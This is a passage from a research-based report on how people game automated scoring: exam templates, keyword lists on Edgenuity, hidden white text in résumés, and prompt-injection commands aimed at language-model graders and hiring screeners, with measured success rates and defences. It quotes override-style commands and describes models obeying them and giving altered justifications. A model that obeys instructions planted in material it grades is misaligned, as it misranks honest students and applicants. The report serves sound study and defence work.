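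This is very direct evidence of gaming because it comes from answers in a real exam and from the coaching market around it. However, Pearson removed the percentages from its chart, so outsiders can't tell how common templates are. In the exercise with 4,000 answers, the first markers labelled 2,859 as templated, but that is not a rate for the whole exam unless the answers were a random sample. Samant and colleagues also don't estimate how many marks a template gains. Encouragingly, they report that online videos increasingly warn candidates that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they must address the question and write correct English around it.

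### Keyword lists at Edgenuity

Pupils on Edgenuity, an American platform for online school courses, could try again on the next question, whereas a candidate in a language exam has to wait for a result and pay to try again. In September 2020, with schools teaching remotely, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles called Lazare Simmons got 50 out of 100 for his first history assignment. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark came back less than a second after he submitted his answers, so his mother, Dana Simmons, realised that no teacher had read them.

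A student's mother looked at the model answers that Edgenuity showed at the end and guessed that the software was searching for expected keywords. From then on, her son wrote two full sentences followed by a list of anything that seemed relevant. For a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, the list included wealth, caravan, ship, India and China, according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. His mother said that this got him 100% on every assignment, and that he had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing", The Independent reported.

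Another student entered keywords when "completely clueless" and found that this worked more often than not. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that some pupils copied the question into the answer box and got full marks, which makes sense if a question contains some of the words that belong in its answer.

These are a few people's accounts, and nobody counted how many pupils used the trick. But the accounts agree, and the trick is so simple that there is little reason to doubt them. More than 20,000 American schools used the platform, so many pupils could have tried it. Short answers were only a small part of the work, which limits how far the trick could raise a course grade.

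Edgenuity said its algorithms were not supposed to "supplant" grading by teachers, according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020). That defence is reasonable only if teachers did look at the answers, and a teacher who looked would easily have noticed a list of nouns after two sentences. It is unclear whether the company later changed the grader. Curmudgucation argues more broadly that a program that can't read in good faith teaches pupils that writing in good faith is foolish. This is its reply to defenders of machine scoring, who often object that an essay written to fool the machine was not a good-faith effort.

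### Measuring how far a scorer can be gamed

Edgenuity could have discovered the problem before any pupil did. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, worked out a way to test a scorer for it, and ETS patented a version. Take a set of real answers and score them. Alter every answer by the same fixed rule, one that adds nothing to its content, and score them again. The average rise is the scorer's susceptibility to that trick:

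lift = average of [score(altered answer) − score(original answer)]

If 100 answers average 1.4 marks before the change and 1.9 after it, the lift is 0.5 marks. Nobody has to mark the answers by hand, because the altered ones deserve no more marks than the originals.

Higgins and Heilman tested three strategies on three open-source programs that had done best in a public competition to score short answers. The strategies were making the answer longer, adding words from the question, and adding general academic words. According to a summary by Cahill and colleagues, some simple strategies had a significant effect, and susceptibility varied greatly between programs and could not be predicted from a program's design alone.

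In the patent *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) give figures for what appears to be the same kind of experiment, with three engines and ten questions. They repeated each answer up to twice, added up to 30 words from the question and up to 30 academic words, and tried the combinations. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised one engine's scores by more than a point on average. Repetition alone added only 0.18 of a point for that engine, and the other two engines were less susceptible to it. All three gave some credit for words copied from the question, as Edgenuity's grader apparently did.

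The one-point figure is an upper estimate of what a student could gain from these tricks, because the researchers picked the combination that raised the score most on each question after seeing the results. A student sitting an exam would have to guess. But one who gets a mark within a second, as Lazare Simmons did, can look for the best combination in a cruder way by trying different tricks and comparing the marks.

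According to the patent, a company that finds its engine vulnerable to padding can also have it flag answers more than four standard deviations longer than average, or give them a low score. That would stop the most extreme padding but miss moderately padded answers.

### Language models as graders

Higgins and Heilman's method of testing scorers works just as well on a language model, though a list of nouns should be less likely to raise its scores. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes such a test of a scorer built on GPT-5 models, using meaningless padding, repeated text, misspellings and off-topic answers. The researchers expected misspellings to matter little, since more capable models generally handle them better. They also expected an off-topic answer to score higher if it showed the qualities the question was meant to bring out. If so, a candidate could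 still gain by reciting a fluent answer to a different question, which is the weakness that templates exploit.

A longer essay may still get a higher mark. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, cite earlier findings that language models acting as judges have a "verbosity bias", a preference for longer answers. They did not test this by padding essays, but they measured how closely such graders' marks match human ones. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, which anyone can download, marked essays without special training. On nearly 25,000 essays by American pupils, the best agreement score with human marks was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. When the models had to give English learners' essays separate marks for six qualities, such as cohesion and grammar, the best score was only 0.32.

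Kucia and colleagues found that the models graded polish more strictly than people did and were especially harsh on grammar and conventions. Students may therefore gain more from running an essay through a grammar checker when a model grades it than when a person does, though the study didn't test this.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports an Estonian experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the national school-leaving exam and then marked them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points and the other one 26. With the same fairly strict instructions, it gave real students an average of 18.2. Among 764 student essays, one human marker had given full marks to seven and the other to two, and no essay got full marks from both. The model may favour its own fluent style, or its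 essays may have been very good, but without human marks for those 20 essays there is no way to tell. A student who submitted one would be handing in work they hadn't written, which is a more ordinary kind of cheating than gaming the grader.

Language models bring a new weakness to essay grading because they can follow instructions that students write into their essays. Karjus and colleagues took 100 ninth-grade essays, added one sentence ordering the grader to award top marks, and had GPT-4.1 mark them again. Every score rose, by 2 to 16 points out of 27 and by 6.43 on average. They describe the investigation as small and unsystematic, and their prompt had no protection against such instructions.

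Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, ran a much larger test, with 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science and 100 real student answers to each. They assumed a student who has never seen the marking guide, doesn't know which model is grading and has to add the same text to every answer. They compared short instructions written by people, instructions that another language model had refined by trial and error, and long passages of invented marking examples. Across five graders, the added text raised the mark in an average of 56.9% of cases.

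Individual models differed widely from the average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, raised its mark for every answer that carried a hand-written instruction, by between 40% and 83% of the available range depending on the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Both kinds of instruction raised its marks in fewer than 10% of cases, and on some questions it marked the altered answers slightly lower than the originals. The invented examples, which contain no order to refuse, worked on it much more often, raising 72% of its marks on one set of questions. Refining the instructions automatically helped less than one might expect, because an attacker who sees only a number can learn that an attempt failed but not why.

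Li and colleagues then tried two defences. The first, a warning in the grader's instructions, changed honest students' marks by less than 1%, but added text still worked more than 30% of the time on most of the models. On Llama 3.1, 95% of the hand-written instructions still worked. The second defence was a separate filter that checks answers before grading. The best filter tested, PIGuard, caught 94% of the hand-written instructions, 88% of the refined ones and 78% of the invented examples.

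The filter's false alarms would matter more in a real class than they did in the experiment. Judging by the figures for hand-written instructions, the filter wrongly flags about 4 honest answers in 1,000. If 100 students out of 10,000 tried the trick, it would catch about 94 of them but also flag about 40 honest students, so a school could not treat a flag as proof. A teacher could sort the flagged answers in minutes by reading them, because instructions to the grader are easy to tell apart from chemistry answers.

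In both experiments the researchers added the instructions themselves, and neither paper reports a student who had done so. The experiments demonstrate a weakness, but no classroom case has yet been documented, whereas researchers have found hidden instructions in real résumés. One reason may be that a person reading an essay could mistake a template for bad writing, but would recognize a sentence demanding full marks as cheating.

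### Which answers reach a person

Most of these tricks work only if no person reads the answer. Advisories send some odd answers to a human marker, and an engine that estimates how reliable each mark is can also pass on the doubtful ones. In Texas and New Jersey, about a quarter of answers are meant to go to human markers.

How much protection this gives depends on how a state picks the quarter of answers that go to human markers. If it picked at random, a gamed answer would have a three-in-four chance of keeping its machine score. Picking answers that look odd or that the engine scores with low confidence is a better use of the markers' time, and it should catch keyword lists, pages of repetition and many honest answers in an unusual style. It is weaker against gamed answers that resemble ordinary good work. E-rater's advisories missed BABEL's essays at first, and an engine that has been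 manipulated into giving a top mark may give it with high confidence. It would make sense to combine the two methods, using the random sample mainly to find tricks that the flags don't yet catch.

European exam boards have less freedom to automate marking. The EU's AI Act classes exam scoring as high-risk, and Karjus and colleagues read it as ruling out fully automated marking of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. They want assessors to keep responsibility for the final mark and treat the model's mark as advice. Human review would probably stop an essay that orders its grader to award full marks. It would be less effective against templates, which Pearson's markers let through until they had seen the same one several times.

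## Hidden keywords in résumés

A job applicant can guess which words the software rewards more easily than a student padding an exam answer can, because the job advert lists the skills the employer wants and the software usually looks for the same words. An applicant who has only some of those skills can copy the rest into the résumé in white text. Whether this helps depends on how the employer's software processes the file.

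### What happens to an uploaded résumé

White text enters an applicant tracking system at the first step, when the system extracts the characters from the file. Many systems discard colour and font size during extraction, so later steps that work from the extracted text cannot distinguish the keyword "payroll" in white from the same word in black.

The system then parses the text into fields using cues such as headings, and it sometimes misreads honest applicants' résumés. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) warned that a system might drop an entire section headed "Professional Accomplishments" instead of "Work Experience". Parsers have improved since, but a block of hidden words can still end up in the skills field, merge with the description of the last job or turn into gibberish, depending on the system.

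The software then matches the résumé to the job advert. The simplest method counts how many of the advert's terms appear in the résumé. Another turns both documents into lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists have the same proportions. In *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021) tested two ways of producing these numbers, TF-IDF and a sentence encoder. TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it appears in the document and the fewer other documents contain it, so the name of an accounting package counts for more than "team". A sentence encoder is a neural network that gives similar numbers to passages with similar meanings.

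After the system sorts the applicants by score, a recruiter starts opening résumés and may discover hidden text. Some systems show the recruiter the extracted text, in which the white words look like all the others, according to College Recruiter's *The new arms race*. Other systems show the original file, where the white words stay invisible until someone selects all the text. Business Insider mentions odd spacing and a large blank area at the bottom of the page as further clues.

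In an invented example, an advert for an accounts assistant lists ten terms. An applicant's résumé has six of them (bookkeeping, payroll, invoicing, reconciliation, VAT and Excel) but lacks Sage, Xero, forecasting and audit. Its score of 60% puts it 90th out of 250, and the recruiter has time to open only 40. The applicant adds the four missing terms in white text. The extractor now finds all ten, and the résumé goes to the top of the list with a score of 100%.

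The hidden words got the recruiter to open the résumé, but they can't help any further because the recruiter sees only six of the ten terms on the page.

Cosine similarity makes the trick a little harder to overdo. If every distinct term counts equally, the formula is

similarity = shared terms / √(terms in advert × terms in résumé)

Suppose the résumé has 36 distinct terms, including the six that match. Its similarity to the advert is 6/√360, or 0.32. The four hidden terms raise this to 10/√400, or 0.50. But if the applicant also hides 60 fashionable skills that the advert doesn't mention, the similarity falls back to 10/√1,000, or 0.32.

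### How the trick spreads

Job applicants were hiding white text in their résumés before ChatGPT existed. Zhang and colleagues found skills and job-related text hidden in résumés from 2019, and a recruiter in PennWest's *I Had To Reject The Application* (2022) said the trick had been going around for years and that many recruiters knew about it. College Recruiter compares the trick to packing a web page's invisible tags with popular search terms.

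Since then, the trick has resurfaced about once a year as a way to beat AI. The Washington Post reported on it in the summer of 2023, prompting comment from the security writer Bruce Schneier. *Job seekers are using tricks like the ‘white font’ hack* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) described applicants reviving it a year later. In 2025 applicants turned to hidden commands addressed to chatbots, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*. Another viral post restarted the discussion in August 2026, according to MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026).

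Most of the advice now spreads through TikTok, YouTube and Reddit. Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old applicant in Britain, told the New York Times that he saw the idea on TikTok in July 2025 and immediately added a hidden line to his résumé. Human-resources staff post warnings against it on TikTok too. Some applicants may not know they are using the trick. Tianlong Chen, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) that some may have downloaded a résumé template that already contained hidden text.

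### Do the systems reject most résumés unseen?

Much of the trick's appeal comes from a claim that applicant tracking systems reject 75% of résumés before a person looks at them. Fortune reported that the figure probably came from a study by Preptel, but didn't explain how Preptel had arrived at it. Preptel sold job-search services, so it had a reason to make the software sound hard to get past.

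Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?* reports interviews with 25 American recruiters in September and October 2025. Twenty-three said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for content or formatting. The other two had set theirs to reject applicants who fell below a threshold for match or experience. There may have been three such recruiters. Enhancv says these two used Bullhorn and BambooHR, but elsewhere it describes a user of a third system, Phenom, who also rejects low scores automatically.

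The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Enhancv also sells a résumé builder, and recruiters have some reason to say that they don't let software reject people. Still, if automatic rejection for missing keywords were normal, more of it would probably have turned up among 25 recruiters who used more than ten different systems.

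The software does automatically reject applicants who give wrong answers to the "kill questions" that the ICO described. One human-resources vice-president told Enhancv that a question about US residence and visa sponsorship removed perhaps 30% of applicants for technical jobs. Hidden keywords can't help with these questions, because the system takes the answers from the application form, not the résumé.

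The strongest reply to Enhancv is that an employer can ignore a résumé without rejecting it. University of Kentucky's *Yes, Virginia, ATS do reject candidates based on the keywords* (2024) argues that if recruiters read only the top-ranked applications, the system has in effect rejected everyone else. Enhancv's own figures support this. Its recruiters said a technology job can attract more than 2,000 applicants, and one described starting interviews after the first 300 or so résumés if enough of them were strong. With 2,000 applicants, that would leave about 85% of the résumés unread even if the software rejected none.

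Adding keywords to raise a match score helps only if the score decides who gets read. Of Enhancv's recruiters, 52% said that applying early helps because they review applications in the order they arrive, and a perfect score gains little in such a queue. The score matters more at companies that use software to filter or rank candidates. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany and found that over 90% of the employers used recruiting software this way at the first stage. For highly skilled jobs, 88% agreed that the process removed qualified people because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description. The survey doesn't measure how many people this happened to, but it suggests that applicants have reason to worry about missing words.

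### What 196,682 résumés contained

The best evidence on how many people hide keywords is the study by Zhang and colleagues. Its résumés came from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that took part in the research and now uses the detectors in its products. They included 83,277 from a candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and 113,405 from various employers' applicant tracking systems between July 2019 and December 2025.

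Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first uses simple rules to flag text that a person could hardly see because it is tiny, nearly the same colour as its background or leaves almost no ink on the page. It then passes only the flagged excerpts to a language model, which decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives a model pictures of the pages along with the extracted text and asks it to find words that are in the text but not in the pictures.

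The researchers ran both detectors on the more recent set of résumés, using GPT-5 as the model. Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual analyzer only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

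Precision is the share of flagged résumés that contain an injection. The cascade detector flagged 793 résumés. If all 517 in the first row and 60% of the 276 in the second contain one, about 683 flags are correct, or 86.1%. The same calculation gives the visual analyzer 558 out of 602, or 92.7%. The cascade detector's false flags came mostly from decorative text, watermark fragments and unusual headers, while the visual analyzer sometimes wrongly reported that visible text was missing from the page.

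The researchers used the cascade detector for the main count because running it on all the résumés would cost about $20, compared with $2,680 for the visual analyzer. The cascade detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the candidate-matching set and 0.91% in the older set.

The count of 2,030 includes false alarms and may also miss some injections, so it may not be the conservative lower bound that Zhang and colleagues call it. If 86.1% are real, the number drops to about 1,750, or 0.9% of all the résumés. The number of missed cases is much less certain. A sample of 100 contained none, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean more than 1,800 among the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged. The researchers checked only the recent set, so the precision for older résumés could be different.

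Most of the flagged résumés (90.5% in the candidate-matching set and 95.7% in the older one) contained only data injections, most often lists of skills. Others hid invented work experience, requirements copied from the advert, or qualifications. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer data because it is more reliable. When the software splits a résumé into fields, a hidden "Hire Me" probably gets lost, whereas a hidden "Python" can go into the list of skills.

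Applicants of all sorts hid keywords, at fairly similar rates. In the candidate-matching set, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree, 1.07% for those with a bachelor's and 0.56% for those with a doctorate, though the doctorate figure is based on only seven résumés with hidden keywords. Technology had by far the most cases, mainly because it had so many applicants.

### Whether the practice is growing

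The study's data show a rise in hidden injections followed by a fall, although its abstract says they have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the older set, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back down to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the candidate-matching set, the rate fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

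The jump in 2024 was probably real. If the older résumés are spread evenly over the period, each half-year has about 8,700, and the number flagged rose from roughly 60 to 105, a larger increase than chance would usually produce. Zhang and colleagues think publicity about prompt injection caused the jump, and that applicants later became more careful as employers became aware of the practice. They didn't test either idea. Publicity about prompt injection would explain hidden commands better than hidden lists of skills, so the revival of the white-text trick on social media seems at least as likely a cause.

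Kingery, writing for Duke University, says that the trend is accelerating and that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This presumably refers to the estimated number of injected résumés in the candidate-matching product, which did grow. But if that number rose sevenfold while the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Employers therefore have more hidden text to deal with, although an individual applicant was less likely to be hiding any.

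### Why general detectors missed most of it

Several programs are designed to detect prompt injection in any kind of text. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained a confirmed injection. PromptArmor caught seven of the 100 and PromptGuard caught five, and about half of their alarms were false. DataSentinel caught 87, but its precision was only 0.9%, so it must also have flagged more than 9,000 clean résumés.

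PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for commands, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. A hidden list of build tools contains no command and reads just like a visible list on another résumé. Only its colour is suspicious, and these detectors receive plain text, which doesn't include colour. Résumés are also long, so even a hidden command is a small part of the text being checked. Both of hireEZ's detectors avoid the problem by analysing the page itself.

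### Three other estimates

Estimates of how common hidden text is vary widely. In the New York Times article, ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the US, said it finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. In the same article, Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 American job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters.

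| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text that looked intended to influence screening | about 1% |
| Greenhouse's platform | Résumés with a "trick" | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | AI-scanned résumés with hidden text | about 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey | Job seekers who said they had done it | 41% |

Different definitions could explain part of the gap between 1% and 10%. ManpowerGroup's figure is for hidden text, some of which may be accidental, while Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude accidents. But Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that this can't explain the whole gap. The cascade detector's rules flagged only about 2% of résumés before the language model removed the innocent ones, so counting all hidden text would only have roughly doubled hireEZ's figure.

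The rest of the difference could come from looser rules or a different sample. Judging by its own numbers, ManpowerGroup scans about a million résumés a year with AI, and these may be for jobs where the trick is popular. If it counts submissions rather than applicants, someone who sends the same résumé to 20 vacancies would also count 20 times. ManpowerGroup hasn't published its method, so these explanations can't be checked. The 1% figure has better support because two companies arrived at it separately and one published its methods and error rates.

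The 41% is hard to believe, even though it is a share of people rather than résumés and so could be higher than the other figures without contradicting them. If those job seekers sent as many applications as everyone else, an overall rate of 1% would mean they hid text in only about one application in 40. Most people who go to the trouble of making such a résumé would surely use it more often. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of visible keywords, or of getting ChatGPT to tailor a résumé to an advert. In the same survey, 22% of hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompts. That fits a 1% rate easily, because a manager who receives 100 résumés at that rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one with hidden text.

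### Do hidden keywords win interviews?

The available evidence is about scores and rankings, and nobody has properly measured whether hidden text in résumés affects hiring decisions. The hireEZ résumés were not linked to hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test injections on working systems because that could have harmed real applicants.

Samadi and colleagues ranked 100 real computer science résumés against 50 job adverts. They then added to each résumé in turn between one and 50 words or phrases from the advert, choosing those that would most increase its similarity to the advert. The résumé rose by an average of 16 places with the sentence encoder and 25 with TF-IDF. Adding ten single words raised it by an average of 12 places with the encoder and 48 with TF-IDF. A résumé starts in the middle of the list on average and can rise by only about 50 places, so the 48-place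 rise put almost every résumé at or near the top.

The researchers didn't hide the words, but a scorer that works from extracted text would give the same result if they were in white text. The conditions favoured the applicant, though. The researchers knew how the scorer worked and could test every word before choosing, and none of the other 99 applicants was trying anything similar. An applicant who copies words from the advert without access to the scorer should expect a smaller rise.

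Hidden keywords mostly work less well on language models. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, had models grade 150 pairs of jobs and candidates as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden keywords and counted how often the grade went up. It rose in 6.6% of cases with GPT-4o Mini and in no more than 22.5% with nine other model configurations, but in 82.4% with GPT-5 and 93.7% with GPT-5 Mini when these were set to do minimal reasoning. When GPT-5 Mini was set to reason at length, the grade rose in only 9.1% of cases, so an employer who chooses a cheaper setting may get a screener that is much easier to manipulate.

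Invented work experience worked better than keywords on every model tested, and raised the grade in 40% of cases with GPT-4o Mini. This makes sense, because a model that reads in context should give more credit for a job in which someone used Python than for the word "Python" alone. Inventing experience is also lying, which a reference check could expose. These percentages may not carry over to real PDFs, because the researchers left in formatting code and labels that marked the added text as hidden, and a PDF extractor would not normally pass these to the model.

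Practitioners who have commented on the white-text trick are divided. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, said that it works but might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions no data behind this estimate. Schneier (2023), in *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, doubted that the trick would get anyone a job, since people would eventually notice that the applicant lacked the skills. One of his readers replied that it helps when an advert demands five years' experience in a technology that is two years old. An applicant who fails the keyword match because the requirements are unrealistic may still be able to do the job, and so may pass the recruiter's later checks.

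In the most striking success story in The Star, a recent graduate got one interview from roughly 60 applications, then hid instructions to the chatbot, rather than keywords, in her résumé and got six from the next 30 or so. The difference is too big to be luck alone, but a reporter looking for people who have used a trick is likely to hear from the ones it worked for.

### What recruiters do when they find it

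Many recruiters reject applicants who use hidden text. Natalie Park, who recruits for the software company Commercetools, finds it almost every week and turns those applicants down because she wants people who present themselves honestly. The recruiter in PennWest's article did the same, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports warnings that companies could blacklist such applicants.

Other recruiters are more forgiving. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found Tom Oliver's hidden line after turning all the text in the résumé black, and phoned him about it. Taylor said some managers consider the trick deceitful and others a "stroke of genius". Oliver didn't get the job. The recruiter in MATR's article doesn't blame candidates, and argues that employers have built systems that reward people for knowing how to talk to machines.

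College Recruiter advises employers to have a person review résumés with hidden text rather than reject them automatically, because detectors make mistakes. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate of precision, about 280 of the 2,030 résumés they flagged contained no deliberate injection. An employer who rejected every flagged applicant would have turned those people away over a watermark or a decorative heading, along with anyone who had unknowingly used a template with hidden text.

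## Résumés that address the language model

When a language model reads a résumé, the applicant can try not only hidden keywords that claim skills but also sentences that claim none, such as praise for the candidate or an instruction to recommend them. These sentences wouldn't help with a keyword matcher, because job advertisements don't list "exceptional candidate" as a requirement, but they may change a language model's ranking.

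Few applicants write instructions to the language model in their résumés. Zhang and colleagues flagged 2,030 résumés, of which only about 140 contained instructions. About 60% of those 140 combined several techniques, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions followed by praise, and about 28% contained blunt requests like "Hire Me". None contained the meaningless strings that researchers generate by computer to attack a particular model.

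### One sentence in a pool of ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far one added sentence can move a candidate in a model's ranking. They gave a model a job advert for an IT support specialist and ten invented résumés in the same template, and asked it to rank the candidates from 1 to 10 without ties. Then they added either a descriptive or an instructive sentence to one résumé and asked again. The descriptive sentence was "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate." In the instructive one, they told the model to class the candidate as superior to all the others, whatever the résumé contained.

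They used two measures:

rank gain = rank without the sentence − rank with the sentence

success rate = share of rounds in which the rank gain is above zero

A candidate who moves from 7th to 3rd has a rank gain of 4. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience, the minimum the advert required. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. Each result covers 100 rounds, with the résumés randomly reshuffled each time.

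| Candidate with the added sentence | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2: rank gain | Success rate | GPT-4o-mini: rank gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | Descriptive | 4.16 | 86.2% | 0.64 | 7.4% |
| Equal pool | Instructive | 4.09 | 85.4% | 2.36 | 59.7% |
| Mixed pool, ten years | Descriptive | 1.46 | 59.2% | 0.11 | 13.6% |
| Mixed pool, ten years | Instructive | 1.96 | 79.0% | 1.03 | 49.0% |
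| Mixed pool, five years | Descriptive | 3.04 | 41.0% | −0.04 | 6.8% |
| Mixed pool, five years | Instructive | 6.50 | 93.2% | 2.64 | 45.6% |

Among equal candidates, DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the résumé by about four places whether it contained the praise or the command. The maximum average gain is 4.5 places, from an average starting rank of 5.5 to first. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often followed the command.

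GPT-4o-mini's two figures for praise in the equal pool, a 7.4% success rate and an average rank gain of 0.64, are hard to reconcile. No résumé can rise more than nine places, so almost every success would have had to move a candidate from last place to first. One of the figures may be wrong, though both suggest a small effect.

In the mixed pool, the less experienced candidates gained most from the command, partly because they started lower. But DeepSeek-V3.2's figures imply that five-year candidates with the command had an average rank of about 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. They also imply that this command put the weaker candidate above stronger ones almost every time, whereas Baxi and colleagues write that injection can do so "occasionally".

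The benefit shrank as more candidates used the same sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained it. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern for the command. In the mixed pool, the gains shrank as more candidates with the same experience used the tactic.

Part of this decline occurs because the more résumés have the sentence, the fewer there are without it to overtake. If a model ranked all k résumés with the sentence above the rest, they would rise by an average of (10 − k)/2 places, which is 4.5 for one résumé, 2.5 for five and 1 for eight. This can't explain the whole decline, though, because more than half of the eight would still move up at least one place. DeepSeek-V3.2 probably also gave the sentence less weight when nearly every résumé had it.

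These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to a real vacancy. Baxi and colleagues tested one job, with pools of ten résumés that differed in little except years of experience, and newer models have since replaced the two they used. A real pool has hundreds of applicants who differ in many ways, so a model would have more differences to rank them by, and a line of praise would probably have less effect. Baxi and colleagues treat the results as evidence of when a ranking is vulnerable, not as a general estimate of how far a sentence can move it.

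### Commands found on Indeed

The job site Indeed has found hidden commands in résumés that real applicants uploaded. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025), a workshop paper by two Indeed employees, includes 13 examples, all in tiny white text. In most of them, the applicant tells ChatGPT or "AI" to disregard its instructions and dictates the verdict. One contains the phrase "exceptionally well-qualified candidate", which is also in the line that Louis Taylor found in Tom Oliver's résumé, so applicants are probably copying from the same posts.

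Akdemir and Levy tested ten longer snippets rather than these 13. They drafted the ten with Google's Gemini and then edited them. A model rated how much evidence a résumé contained for each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (none) to 4. An injection counted as successful if it produced a statistically significant drop in the share of zeros. They tried the ten injections on five OpenAI models with 12 prompt designs and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments. Each experiment covered 50 pairs of jobs and job seekers, with 485 criteria in total.

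| Model | Successful injections, all prompts | With the best prompt | With the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

The prompt mattered as much as the model. All ten injections worked on gpt-4.1-mini with one prompt, and none did with another. The best design put the résumé in a separate message, marked it as untrusted and surrounded it with warnings that an attack was under way. The output format had a less predictable effect. Requiring the model to state whether the résumé contained a manipulation attempt cut the injections' success rate from 54% to 34% with one prompt, but raised it from 50% to 54% with another.

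An injection could score 0% and still have had some effect, because Akdemir and Levy set a strict statistical threshold to account for their many comparisons. If about 34% of the ratings were zeros to begin with, as in their full dataset, an injection would have had to cut that share to roughly 23% to count as a success. Smaller reductions, which an applicant might still value, would not have counted.

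Success also depended on the type of injection. A claim that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate worked in 46.7% of experiments, while a plain order to ignore all instructions worked in 16.7%. The plain order most resembles what Indeed found in real résumés, so the averages in the table may overstate what a typical applicant would achieve.

### Newer models and their explanations

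*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models that anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers put commands at the top, middle or end of invented résumés for 14 jobs. Without protection, three of the models often followed the commands. The paper reports that separating the résumé from the employer's instructions can cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but the effect varied by model. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following commands under a marking method that worked well on MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

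The researchers also checked the reasons the models gave for their decisions, making 2,191 comparisons that covered commands in résumés and unauthorised requests from an employer's staff. The decision flipped in the attacker's favour in 93 comparisons, and each time the written assessment picked up a new error or contradiction. In one example, the model changed a candidate's requirements from "not met" to "met". When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. A recruiter who compares the assessment with the résumé might therefore catch a manipulated decision, but one who reads only the assessment could find it convincing.

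In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) asked two versions of Qwen 3 30B, a small model, to choose among three invented applicants for a data science job that required a master's degree or a doctorate. The worst applicant had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Without an injection, both versions picked the applicant with a doctorate. After Wirth hid a command in the cashier's CV, both recommended the cashier.

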